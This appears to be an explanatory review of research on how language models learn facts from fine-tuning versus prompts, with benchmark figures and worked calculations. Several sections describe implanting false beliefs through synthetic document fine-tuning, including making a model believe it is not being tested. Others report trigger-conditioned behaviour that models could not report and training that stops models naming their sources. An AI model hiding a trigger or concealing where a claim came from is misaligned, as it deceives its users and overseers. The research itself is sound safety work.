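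This explanation is incomplete. Different training runs produced quite different vectors for the same function. The learned vectors also hardly resembled the simplest candidate, the difference between the model's vectors for the real concept and for its code name, so v isn't simply the model's representation of "Tokyo". The vectors for cities and functions didn't translate into meaningful words either. When Wang and colleagues applied LoRA to all the layers, the model almost completely failed to infer the cities and functions, so the single-layer result may not explain how GPT-3.5 succeeded.

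They also trained models to take risks only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. The models learned this conditional behaviour, and a single fixed vector was enough to produce it. But the models couldn't report that they had a trigger, whether the researchers used LoRA or the vector.

### Statements that go against the examples

Training data can also contain a general statement that conflicts with the pattern of its examples. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which it refused to discuss problems with any part of the body but helped with broken objects. Other documents said the assistant should give advice about certain body parts that the conversations never mentioned, such as hips. They compared this model with one trained on the conversations alone.

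The statements had a small effect, raising the log-odds that the model would begin its answer with "Sure" rather than "Sorry" by 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.94). Meinke and Evans equate this to a rise from 1% to 3%, but an increase of 0.58 multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise a probability of 1% only to 1.8%.

A second experiment used profiles of teachers. For example, 80% of the teachers from European countries in the profiles might be men, alongside a separate statement that nearly all teachers in Italy, a country missing from the profiles, were women. The statements shifted the log-odds by 0.31 in the smallest GPT-3 model and 0.52 in the largest, which has more than 400 times as many weights. The largest shift without extra supporting statements was 1.46, in Llama-2 7B. If a model started with a 20% chance that an Italian teacher is a woman, a shift of 0.52 would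 raise that chance to about 30%, and a shift of 1.46 would raise it to about 52%. A model that followed the statement would put the chance at around 90%.

Some of this effect could come from matching words, because "female" and "Italy" appear together in the statements. Meinke and Evans tested this with statements that named only Italian cities, and others that used "women" in place of "female". The effects were smaller but mostly still statistically significant, and the simplest word matching can't explain them. They could come from what the researchers call "rudimentary reasoning", or from an association between related ideas, such as Milan and Italy.

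Every statement in these experiments competed with conflicting examples, so the results don't show that statements always have a weak effect. Training on documents that consistently assert a false claim can make a model treat the claim as true in most of its answers.

### Which conclusions training reaches

A model draws new conclusions from a trained fact most easily when the fact connects to something the model can already do, such as linking Tokyo to the Japanese language. Training on many documents can also teach the model a conclusion that none of them states, if a single familiar idea makes them all easier to predict. Neither process helps much with recalling an isolated fact in reverse or combining two invented facts that the model has never seen together, because pretraining supplied no link for the model to use. These processes also don't check whether a conclusion is true, so a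 coincidental pattern can spread in the same way as a real one.

Even a fact from pretraining may not support new conclusions. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) divides the facts a model can recall into "active" ones, which support new conclusions in a given task, and "inert" ones, which don't. An inert fact is close to a floating belief. One of the paper's tests checks whether a model that has learned to answer "crab" for Paris also answers "crab" for Munich, which it would have to infer from what it already knows about the two cities.

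A fact was more likely to be active if a linear method could read it from the model's internal vectors before fine-tuning. This was a better predictor than how well the model could recall the fact, and it remained so after the researchers controlled for recall, the size of the relation and how often the subject appears in text. The evidence is a correlation, so it doesn't establish that making an inert fact easier to read in this way would make it active.

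## The limits of facts given in the prompt

A model can also fail to use facts in its prompt. In the reversal tests, GPT-3 had about the easiest case, with one relevant sentence directly above the question. Facts in real prompts are often harder to use because they may be only implied, buried in a long manual, or in conflict with what the model learned in training.

### A map that the model builds but doesn't use

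In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) built each prompt from a map of 16 or 25 unrelated words, such as "city" and "wing", placed on a square grid or along a line. For a grid, the prompt listed the words along a random walk between neighbouring squares, often for hundreds of words. For a line, it listed random pairs of neighbours. The prompt never described the map, but a reader could reconstruct it by noting which words appeared side by side.

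Language models do something similar internally. As the walk gets longer, their vectors for neighbouring words tend to move closer together. One way to measure this is

E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over neighbouring pairs / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs,

where hᵢ is the average vector for word i. Suppose the words A, B and C are in that order on a line, and their vectors are just the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Then E is (1 + 1)/(1 + 1 + 4), or 1/3. If A is at 1 and B at 0 instead, E rises to 5/6. A low E means that the vectors are laid out like the map.

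Lepori and colleagues tested whether four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights could use this layout. The simplest task was to continue the walk. The models reliably continued it with a neighbouring word when the researchers put the walk at the start of the model's own response. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to reply with the next word, although their vectors reflected the map just as well.

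An induction head could explain part of this difference. To continue a walk that ends in "city", a model only has to find an earlier "city" and copy the word after it, which doesn't require a map. In a reply, formatting tokens come between "city" and the answer, which may break the shortcut. If so, the models' success in the first version isn't evidence that they used the map there either.

In a harder task, the walk was followed by examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. On the 4-by-4 grid, the models were right about 40% of the time. For a one-square rule, naming a random neighbour from the walk would score about 30% on a grid. But when the prompt gave every word's coordinates, some of the models scored above 75% on the same grid. Those models could therefore learn the rule but had trouble applying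 it to a map they had inferred themselves.

Lepori and colleagues call the inferred map "inert", meaning it can be read from the model's vectors but plays no causal role in the answer. They also found that the vectors for the words in the examples reflected the map less well than the vectors for the same words in the walk. That fits their explanation, but measuring the vectors can't establish what caused the wrong answers. Showing the models completed examples of the whole task didn't help, and neither did longer walks.

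Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5, which could write out long chains of thought, did better when the words were on a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Two Gemini models answered almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid, so they too had trouble with the map rather than the rule. Newer models may have less trouble.

The prompt's advantage is therefore clearest for facts that it states directly. When a model has to infer a fact from many fragments, putting the fragments in the prompt may not be enough. For example, GPT-3.5 could identify Paris from distances it learned in training but not from distances in its prompt.

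### Learning from a manual

Users give models long documents more often than random walks. CL-bench, a benchmark from Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Fudan University, tests whether models can learn from such documents. It has 500 documents written by experts, with 1,899 tasks to go with them. The documents include the laws of an invented country, the rules of new games, product manuals and tables of experimental data. Some describe things that don't exist, some alter real facts, and others cover obscure or very recent material. Without the documents, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so what it learned in pretraining was almost never enough to solve them.

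In one task, a model has the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones, and a user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusty wind. The user insists on a command that skips the safety checks, but no such command exists. Gemini 3 Pro correctly rejected the command as nonexistent. However, its alternative plan left out the mandatory command for requesting airspace and did not fill in the drone's number or destination, even though all of this information was in the prompt.

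These are the percentages of tasks that five of the ten tested models solved:

| Model | All tasks | Specialist knowledge | Rule systems | Procedures | Data and simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 23.7 | 23.8 | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1 | 23.7 | 19.0 | 22.6 | 15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.1 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 21.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8 | 15.5 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 10.1 |
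| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 8.0 |

GPT-5.1 had the highest score of the ten models. The models date from 2025, so their successors may do better. Every model scored lowest in the last column, the only category in which the model has to work out a rule from data instead of reading it. This is consistent with the experiments on hidden maps.

The scores make the models look worse at using a prompt than they are. Each task has an average of 16.6 criteria, and a model has to meet all of them. If it met each one 91.7% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve

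0.917^16.6 ≈ 23.7%

of the tasks, which is GPT-5.1's score. Its failures also include many that have little to do with learning facts. Among the tasks it failed, 35.3% of its answers broke a formatting instruction. In 55.3% it ignored something in the document, and in 61.5% it misapplied something. (One answer can have several kinds of error.) Better models tended to ignore less, but every model misapplied information in at least 60% of its failures. Finding the relevant passage therefore seems to be the easier part to improve.

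Dou and colleagues describe how input length affected some of the models they tested. All of these models did worse with longer inputs, and Claude Opus 4.5 had the steepest decline. Length may not be the only reason, because the tasks with the longest inputs also require a harder kind of reasoning. These tasks involve data and simulations, and their inputs average 16,700 tokens, compared with 8,300 for tasks on specialist knowledge.

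Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high increased its CL-bench score only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%, and GPT-5.2 gained nothing or got worse on some kinds of task. Reasoning can help much more with facts learned in training, because it brings them into the context, whereas a CL-bench document is already there.

A low score on CL-bench shows that a model won't always use the information in its prompt. It isn't evidence that training on the same documents would have worked better, because nobody fine-tuned the models on them to compare.

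### When the prompt contradicts training

Some CL-bench documents alter real facts, so a model has to follow the document over what it learned in training. Researchers have long used this kind of conflict to update models with little compute. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023) studied editing a model's knowledge by supplying a new fact in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Other early work on conflicts within the training data suggested that models favour the claim that appears more often, or the one from a source that has seemed more reliable.

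A prompt can't win on frequency. Training may have repeated a fact in thousands of documents, while the prompt contradicts it once. But attention lets the model read the new claim directly, so both versions can affect the next token. In a toy version, attention to the prompt adds 4 to the score for "450" as the temperature for baking a cake, and the weights add 3 to the score for "350". If these are the only two options, softmax gives "450" a probability of

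exp(4)/(exp(4) + exp(3)) ≈ 73%.

If the model had learned the original fact more strongly, so that the weights added 6, the probability would be 12%. Real models also write sentences about the conflict before they answer, which the toy model leaves out.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how the strength of the original knowledge matters. They used 24 false claims in four categories:

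| Category | Example | Conflict with training |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of one event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts specialist knowledge |
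| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic knowledge |

For each claim, Claude wrote 20 system prompts (text that a developer puts before the conversation) meant to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. With these prompts, Llama 3.3 70B usually treated the false claims as true when it wrote code, explained consequences or made rough estimates. The exception was egregious claims in practical tasks. Pasting a long description of the false claim into the system prompt worked less well than the best of the 20 prompts in every test.

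A bare statement has much less influence, at least on a small model. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put 80 false claims in Qwen3-8B's system prompt, one at a time, each as a single sentence inside a tag marked "facts". The model followed the claim in 30% of its responses, but did so without mentioning that the claim came from the prompt in only 8%. The two studies used different prompts and models of very different sizes, so wording alone may not explain the difference.

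Sutradhar and Roger count a response as a failure if it names the prompt as its source, because they want the model to treat the claim as its own knowledge. For most users, though, naming the source would be better. If someone pastes in a report with a doubtful figure, the model should say "according to your report" rather than repeat the figure as fact.

A model may also go along with a strange claim in its system prompt because it treats the claim as an instruction to play a part, not because it believes it. Slocum and colleagues tested this by telling a model to pretend that a false claim was true. The model scored well on open and multiple-choice questions, but poorly once they also told it to scrutinize its own reasoning. Questions that only check whether a model uses a claim therefore can't show whether it believes the claim or is pretending.

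### Implanting a claim with synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning puts a claim into a model's weights by training the model on thousands of generated documents written as if the claim were true. Safety researchers use this method to study how a model behaves when it believes something false, for example that nobody is testing it.

Slocum and colleagues began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true, including supporting details and consequences. For the claim that cakes bake best at 450 °F (the usual figure is 350 °F), the description might explain why professional bakers prefer the higher temperature. A language model then proposed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, came up with specific ideas for each type, wrote the documents and revised them once. For each claim, this produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each,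 or 20 million tokens in total, at a cost of around $80.

The researchers put the same short tag in front of every document, excluded the tag from the loss, and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture with LoRA. Without the tag and the web pages, the model brought up the claim in largely unrelated conversations, an example of excessive salience. With the tag, the model can learn that the claim is a likely topic after the tag rather than everywhere.

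The models typically came to believe the false claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The documents' content mattered more than their apparent authors. Documents that stated the claim clearly and agreed with one another worked best. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones made no difference.

Variety in the training documents had little effect on direct questions but a large effect on whether the model used the claim elsewhere. This may help explain why the results differ from those of the reversal experiments, in which 30 paraphrases of each fact weren't enough. When a model is trained on 40,000 documents about baking at 450 °F, the claim appears in many orders and alongside many of its consequences. Some of what looks like inference may be recall, because the original description included likely implications of the claim.

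### How firmly a model holds a claim

Slocum and colleagues tested whether implanted claims behave like ordinary knowledge. They compared the best of the 20 prompts, synthetic document fine-tuning, and AlphaEdit, which directly changes selected weights so that a subject such as "the best temperature for baking a cake" leads to a new answer.

To test generality, the researchers gave the models tasks that depended on the claim but didn't mention it. A task might be to write a smart oven's software, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly very hot ovens wear out. To test robustness, they challenged the claim. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either.

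| Test | Claim in the prompt | AlphaEdit | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related tasks and estimates | Usually used the claim | Largely failed to use it | Usually used the claim |
| Instruction to distrust what it was taught and use common sense | Belief fell substantially | Little robust belief | Belief fell slightly |
| Finding the errors in a text based on the claim | Belief fell substantially | Little robust belief | Usually missed the false claim |
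| Four-turn debate with a model arguing for the truth | Often gave up the claim | Little robust belief | Usually kept the claim |

The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because the method links a short subject to a short object, so the researchers had to break each long description into single sentences. AlphaEdit often implanted one part of a description without the rest, and rewriting each sentence in more ways didn't help.

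Prompting and document training did about equally well on generality, but document training was more robust. In the debates, the trained models sometimes tried to persuade their opponent, citing details from the invented documents. Longer reasoning didn't weaken their belief either. A version of Qwen3-32B trained to believe that 450 °F was the right temperature mentioned while reasoning that 350 °F was common advice, but still settled on 450 °F. The researchers tested reasoning only up to about 1,200 tokens, after which the model mostly repeated itself, so longer and better reasoning might still weaken the belief.

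#### Claims that are too implausible

Document training was less reliable for blatantly false claims. The model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the mistake in a text about the law, it identified the law as false.

Such claims also needed more distinct documents. The model's belief in one of them, measured with open questions, fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers replaced 40,000 different documents with 2,000 repeated ones, keeping the amount of training the same. The change hardly reduced belief in more plausible claims.

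The original model's probabilities predicted fairly well which claims would be hard to implant. The researchers gave it multiple-choice questions with a true and a false option and recorded the probability it assigned to the false one. For most tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims in how well training worked (r² near 0.6). The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility were less predictive.

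#### Looking for belief inside the model

A model could act as if a claim were true while representing it internally as false. To check, Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal vectors for ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted claims. After either prompting or training on documents, the classifier usually labeled the false claim as true and the original fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. The model therefore appears to believe a prompted claim on this test, even though it tends to drop the claim when challenged.

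They then made the test stricter. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a classifier on the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. If any single direction in the vectors separated true from false across topics, the classifier could learn it. It caught most of the false claims, but among those implanted through document training, it missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

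The classifier flagging an implanted claim doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the classifier may have detected traces of that style. Including true implanted claims reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Sutradhar and Roger got a different result for claims given in the prompt. They translated Qwen3-8B's middle-layer vectors into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. These words came up much more strongly than normal when the untrained model had a false claim in its prompt. Sutradhar and Roger used a smaller model, didn't try to persuade it, and measured something else, so the two findings don't directly contradict each other. But together the findings make it hard to say in general whether a model "knows" that a claim in its prompt is false.

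### Training a model to trust its prompt

How firmly a model holds a prompted claim also depends on its training. Sutradhar and Roger fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims. A tag at the start of each document stated its claim, and the loss covered only the text after the tag, so the model learned to write as though the tag's claim were true. They tested it on claims it had never trained on. On simple questions, the original model adopted the claim without citing the prompt in 9% of responses, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

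The trained model also used new claims in explanations and estimates nearly as often as models trained on those claims, except when the claims concerned events after its training data ended. Its original training had covered nothing about those events, and it tended to name the prompt as its source. When challenged, it kept a claim more often than the untrained model did, but less often than models trained on the claim itself. The researchers asked it whether it was sure, then told it that authoritative references contradicted the claim, and counted only the conversations in which it kept the claim throughout.

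Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the prompt brought its results closer to those of document training. But the reward was almost the same as the measurement, so the model may have learned to stop mentioning where a claim came from without believing the claim any more than before. The method also worked less well on a larger model. Qwen3.6-27B followed about 90% of new claims, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt.

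Document training on a single false claim made models worse at telling real things from invented ones such as Hogwarts. The model trained to trust its tag kept most of that ability.

### Telling a model what it believes

Both of these studies gave models claims about the world, whereas an informal research note, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, gave Qwen3-32B claims about its own beliefs. The generated documents stated that Qwen3 holds a particular belief and that the belief is false. According to one set, Qwen3 wrongly believes that lipoic acid isn't a cofactor for a certain enzyme. The researchers wanted to know whether the model would make this mistake, as it might if it answered by predicting what Qwen3 would say.

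When the documents were in its prompt, the model attributed the false belief to Qwen3 but still gave the correct chemistry, whether the system prompt named it Qwen3 or Claude. After training on about 20,000 such documents, it sometimes gave the false answer, and did so more often when the system prompt named it Qwen3 or told it to play Qwen3.

Training can also make a model overlook a warning that a claim is false, as in the negation neglect experiments, but that wouldn't explain why the answer depended on the name in the system prompt. The model seems to have linked the mistake to Qwen3. But the pattern had exceptions. The model didn't adopt a harmless error about haemoglobin under the Qwen3 prompts, and it was as likely to make a well-known mistake about the Great Wall of China when called Claude as when called Qwen3.

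The trained model repeated harmful mistakes described in the documents less often than harmless ones. This was true of a mistake about when a poisonous nickel compound can form, and the model almost never claimed that eating laundry capsules was safe, except when told to play Qwen3. Either its training to avoid harm suppressed these claims, or it treated them as less likely to be true.

The comparison between training and prompting is rough. The prompts held at most 30,000 tokens of documents, while training used around 20 million. The researchers also sent the documents as a user's first message, followed by a trivial question about them, a set-up they call "pretty jank". In the same set-up, documents about Qwen3's habits, such as refusing harmless questions about China, could change how the model behaved, but the prompt did not change what the model stated as true. The system prompt "You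 are Qwen3" might also work as an instruction to act as the documents describe.

The prompted model was more accurate. It used the information in its prompt that Qwen3 was wrong. The trained model made errors that its training documents had identified as errors.

### Using a claim and holding it true

A claim is usable if the model can reason from it. It is firmly held if the model keeps it when something counts against it. The notation for the two routes shows why these can differ. Let D be the text with the claim, C a later challenge and θ₀ the original weights. A prompted model answers with probability

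p(Q | D, C; θ₀).

The claim and the challenge are both in the context, where the model can read either, and the weights still hold the original fact. If the challenge is true, the weights support it. A model trained on D answers with probability

p(Q | C; θ(D)),

so the challenge has to overcome weights that training has already shifted towards the claim. Prompting makes a claim easy to read and leaves everything that contradicts it in place. Document training changes some of what contradicts it, and with enough varied documents it can make the claim usable as well.

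A model arguably should drop a false claim from its prompt when someone challenges it. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1 to 99 that cakes bake best at 450 °F, and treats seeing the claim in its prompt as 20 times as likely if the claim is true. The odds become 20 to 99, or a probability of 17%. If someone then challenges the claim, and a challenge is 10 times as likely when the claim is false, the odds fall to 2 to 99, or 2%. The robustness test counts this as a failure to hold the belief, even though the model weighed the evidence sensibly and reached the right answer.

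A model can hold firmly to a claim because it applies the same reasoning to more evidence. If it treats the training documents as just ten independent reports, each twice as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, the odds become 1,024 to 99, or 91%. The same challenge would lower that only to 51%. A person who had read ten apparently independent reports might be just as hard to persuade, and just as mistaken if one author had forged them all.

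Training doesn't really involve weighing evidence in this way, however. Someone judging sources would treat a famous institute differently from an unknown one, but in Slocum and colleagues' experiment that difference had no effect. The trained models' robustness therefore isn't a sign of better judgement, though it is useful to researchers who need a model to keep a false belief.

The objection is weaker when the prompted claim is true. If a shop's system prompt says that customers have 14 days to return an item, the chatbot shouldn't give way because a customer insists it is 30. Models need to keep true prompted claims and give up false ones, and tests that use only false claims can't show whether they do. A fairer test would also include surprising true claims and challenge both kinds equally hard. Keeping more of the true claims than the false ones would suggest that a model is using good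 judgement rather than simply yielding to pressure.

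## Making trained facts as usable as prompted ones

Slocum and colleagues got models to use a trained claim widely by training them on thousands of generated documents, many of which spelled out the claim's consequences. A less expensive approach relies on models' ability to reason well about what is in their prompt. A developer can put the new documents in a model's prompt, have the model write down what follows from them, and add its conclusions to the training data.

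### Training on conclusions drawn in the prompt

Lampinen and colleagues call this augmentation, and they tried two versions in the same experiments that compared prompting with fine-tuning. In the local version, they gave a language model one sentence at a time and asked it to reword the sentence and state anything else that follows from that sentence alone. Their instructions included examples, such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In the global version, they put the whole training set in the prompt, repeated one document at the end, and asked the model to work through all the consequences of that document.

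For the invented lighthouse, the two versions might add these sentences:

| Source | Training text |
|---|---|
| Original document | "The architect of the Skerrin Point lighthouse was Edda Vollmer." |
| Local augmentation | "Edda Vollmer designed the lighthouse at Skerrin Point." |
| Global augmentation, using another document that says Vollmer grew up in Trieste | "The architect of the Skerrin Point lighthouse grew up in Trieste." |

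The local sentence trains the model to produce the lighthouse's name after the architect's, which the original did not do. The global sentence states the answer to a two-hop question.

Lampinen and colleagues also split documents into sentences before training, since a model may learn less from a sentence that the preceding text makes easy to predict. Independent splitting makes each sentence a separate training example. Cumulative splitting makes one example from the first sentence, another from the first two, and so on. Splitting made augmentation more effective, even when the researchers kept the amount of data and the number of training steps equal. But on the nonsense hierarchy, splitting without augmentation made the results worse.

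On the celebrity data, where plain fine-tuning had failed, the model picked the right name about as often after augmented fine-tuning as it did with prompting. On the nonsense comparisons and syllogisms, augmentation raised accuracy more than prompting did. It also helped throughout the hierarchy, even on simple rewordings, and in many cases the model did better than with the documents in its prompt. The model still found categories with only one stated fact hard.

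The local instructions call for reversals, so the training data probably included the sentences the test required, and the model only had to recall them in the order it had learned. These results therefore don't show that the model learned to reverse facts. The method is still useful to a developer who wants correct answers, but it works only for conclusions that a person or a model has already written down.

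### Checking the conclusions first

A model can also draw a wrong conclusion, and training on it would make the mistake permanent. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, added a check. Their method has the model write statements that follow from a starting statement, and others that contradict it. The model then estimates how likely each one is to be true. A program labels every statement true or false so as to maximize

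P(label 1) × P(label 2) × … × P(label n),

under one rule. If the starting statement is true, everything that follows from it must be true and everything that contradicts it must be false.

Suppose the starting statement is "Hugo Lind designed the Skerrin Point lighthouse", and the model gives it a 60% chance of being true. It gives 30% to "Hugo Lind was an architect", which it treats as an implication, and 90% to "Edda Vollmer designed the Skerrin Point lighthouse", which contradicts the first. If the first statement is true, the second must be true and the third false, so the score is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.018. If the first is false, each of the others can be either true or false, and the best score is 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252. The program therefore rejects the first statement and trains the model on the one about Vollmer.

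When the starting statement is a new fact from a trusted source, the program labels it true and throws out anything inconsistent with it.

Akyürek and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with MQuAKE, a set of questions that require a model to combine a new fact with others. For example, a model that learns of a new British prime minister should also change its answer about the prime minister's spouse. One of the methods they compared stores the new facts outside the model and looks them up.

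| Method | 10 new facts | 100 new facts | 1,000 new facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the facts | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Looking the facts up | 15.3% | 12.1% | 11.4% |
| Deductive closure training | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

Some of the training text was generated by asking the model to recall related facts first and then combine them with the new one. With ten new facts, training on only this kind of text raised accuracy to 41.7%. All the scores are low, but Llama-2-7B is a small model from 2023, and a newer one should write better implications.

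The method helped less with reversals. When a model had learned who a celebrity's parent was and had to name the child, accuracy rose from 2.2% to 48.3%, while accuracy in the original direction fell from 95.3% to 87.9%. For descriptions of invented people, accuracy on reversals stayed below 16%. Akyürek and colleagues asked for implications in general terms, and they point out that instructions written for this test could trivially produce all the answers. The choice of instructions probably explains much of the difference between their results and Lampinen and colleagues' near-perfect result.

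### Expanding a small library

Both of those methods start from short statements or documents. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) wanted to teach a model the contents of 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens. Training directly on so little text was ineffective, and paraphrasing it soon stopped helping.

Their method, EntiGraph, has two steps. First, a language model reads a document and lists its important people, places and concepts. Then it rereads the document with two or three items from the list and writes about how they are related. A list of 20 items gives 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so even a short document can produce a lot of varied text. For example, a linear algebra textbook might produce separate passages on vectors and linear spaces, and on vectors and matrix decompositions.

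Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write 455 million tokens this way, or about 1.7 million for each source document, whose average length was 5,000 tokens. They trained Llama 3 8B on this text and asked it 4,609 multiple-choice questions without showing it the source documents. Each doubling of the amount of text raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. Training on all of the text improved accuracy 80% as much as making the source documents available when the model answered.

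Training is expensive for a small library. The training used as many tokens as adding a full 5,000-token article to each of 91,000 questions, and writing the training text was an additional cost. Prompting would be much cheaper for a company whose staff ask a few hundred questions a month.

### Why text without new information can help

Every one of these methods trains a model on text that someone could, in principle, have worked out from the original documents. This seems to conflict with a basic result in information theory, the data processing inequality, which states that

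I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

Here I is Shannon's measure of how much information one quantity gives about another, and t is any way of processing X. Rewriting a document can't add information about the answer.

But Shannon's measure assumes a reader with unlimited ability to work things out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced that reader with a restricted class of predictors, V. They define usable information as the drop in the lowest average loss that any predictor in the class can achieve:

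usable information from X about Y = H(Y without X) − H(Y with X),

where H is the average of −log₂ P(correct answer) for the best predictor in V. The class must include predictors that ignore X, so having X can never make the best loss worse.

Suppose there are four lighthouses, and the question is which one Vollmer designed. The predictors in V can only look up a sentence that begins with the name in the question. Without any text, their best prediction gives each lighthouse a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 2 bits.

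| Text available | Lowest loss | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| "The architect of the Skerrin Point lighthouse was Edda Vollmer." | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| The same sentence, plus "Edda Vollmer designed the Skerrin Point lighthouse." | 0 bits | 2 bits |

A predictor that could read any sentence would get 2 bits from either text, so the added sentence helps only the restricted predictors, which get all their information from it.

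Xu and colleagues use the example of an encrypted message. With unlimited computation, anyone who has the public key could recover the plain text, so the encrypted message and the plain text contain the same information in Shannon's sense. Decrypting the message still makes it far more useful to a person. As *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, this doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because processing only makes existing information easier to use.

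Lampinen and colleagues think augmentation works for the same reason. Their training data already implied the reversals and syllogisms, and writing them out put them in a form that fine-tuning could learn. In Chlon and Huang's terms, such text could reduce the decoding loss, the part of the error that comes from failing to use what is in memory. This would explain why augmentation can help, but we can't use it to predict how much, because nobody has worked out which class of predictors describes a fine-tuned language model.

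Some synthetic text may also contain new information. GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model than Llama 3 8B, could have added background knowledge that wasn't in the 265 documents. Lampinen and colleagues' experiments used nonsense words, which makes this much less likely. In one experiment by Akyürek and colleagues, Llama-2-7B used no outside documents. It wrote its own claims, generated implications and contradictions, checked them and trained on the result. Its accuracy at judging claims about real people and things rose from 71.7% to 83.5%.

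### Context distillation

Augmentation trains a model on particular sentences. Context distillation trains it to give the same answers as a model that has the document in its prompt. The model with the document is the teacher, and a copy without it is the student. Let D be the document, x a question, θ₀ the teacher's weights and θ the student's. Training minimizes

loss = Σ KL( p(answer | D, x; θ₀) ‖ p(answer | x; θ) )

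over many questions, usually one token at a time. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P ‖ R) = Σ P(a) log₂ [P(a)/R(a)].

Suppose the teacher assigns Vollmer a probability of 90% and Lind 10%, while the student assigns each 50%. The divergence is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. It reaches zero when the student also assigns 90% and 10%. Distillation therefore preserves more of the teacher's uncertainty than ordinary fine-tuning on the answer "Vollmer", which would push her probability towards 100%.

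The questions can ask about a fact in any direction. If one asks what Vollmer designed, the teacher can answer from the document, and the student trains on the reversed fact. As with augmentation, though, the student practises only what the questions cover.

An early form of the method did poorly in Akyürek and colleagues' tests. It scored between 3% and 5% on MQuAKE, however many facts were involved. On one set of reversals, it raised accuracy from 3.7% to 27.0%, more than deductive closure training did, but lowered accuracy in the original direction from 83.7% to 54.3%.

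Park and colleagues used a simpler version, which they called Self-QA, with their invented news. The model read a news item and wrote questions about it, then answered them in a separate conversation with the news in its prompt. They fine-tuned the model on the questions and answers without the news, using the text of the answers instead of the full probabilities. They compared Self-QA with training on paraphrases and on implications of the news, in Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights.

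Self-QA worked best. In the larger models, it came close to matching prompting on mathematics and coding, but a larger gap remained for news about discoveries, records and events. Paraphrases hardly helped a 14-billion-parameter model. Self-QA required sufficiently capable models both to write the questions and to learn from them, although a strong model trained on a weak model's questions could outperform the weak model.

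The training conversations had to omit the news. When the researchers put it at the start of each conversation, before the question and answer, the model learned almost nothing. They call this contextual shadowing. As with an unsplit document, the model can get the answer from the earlier text, so training has little to correct. The same could happen with a textbook that defines a term and then uses it for the rest of the chapter.

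Fine-tuning on the news also made some models worse at answering when the news was in their prompt, even as they got better at answering from their weights. This happened with all the training methods and in most runs, but training for longer often reversed it.

Distillation can also train a key-value cache and leave the model's weights unchanged. Such a cache normally stores the keys and values that attention computes for a document, so that software can reuse them later. A developer can instead train a much smaller set of keys and values until the model answers as it would with the whole document in its prompt. The model reads this cache through attention, as it reads a prompt. The developer has to store a cache for each document and load the right one, so the cache is closer to a compressed prompt than to a fact in the weights.

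### Learning one fact after another

Most of these experiments trained a model on all the new facts together. A deployed model would have to learn facts as they arrived, without losing the earlier ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on twenty invented facts, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". They trained a LoRA update for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting the next.

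The study compared two kinds of training data. Repeated training used the same statement in two fixed formats. Varied training used 24 examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences shown in a short scenario, and contrasts with what is normally true.

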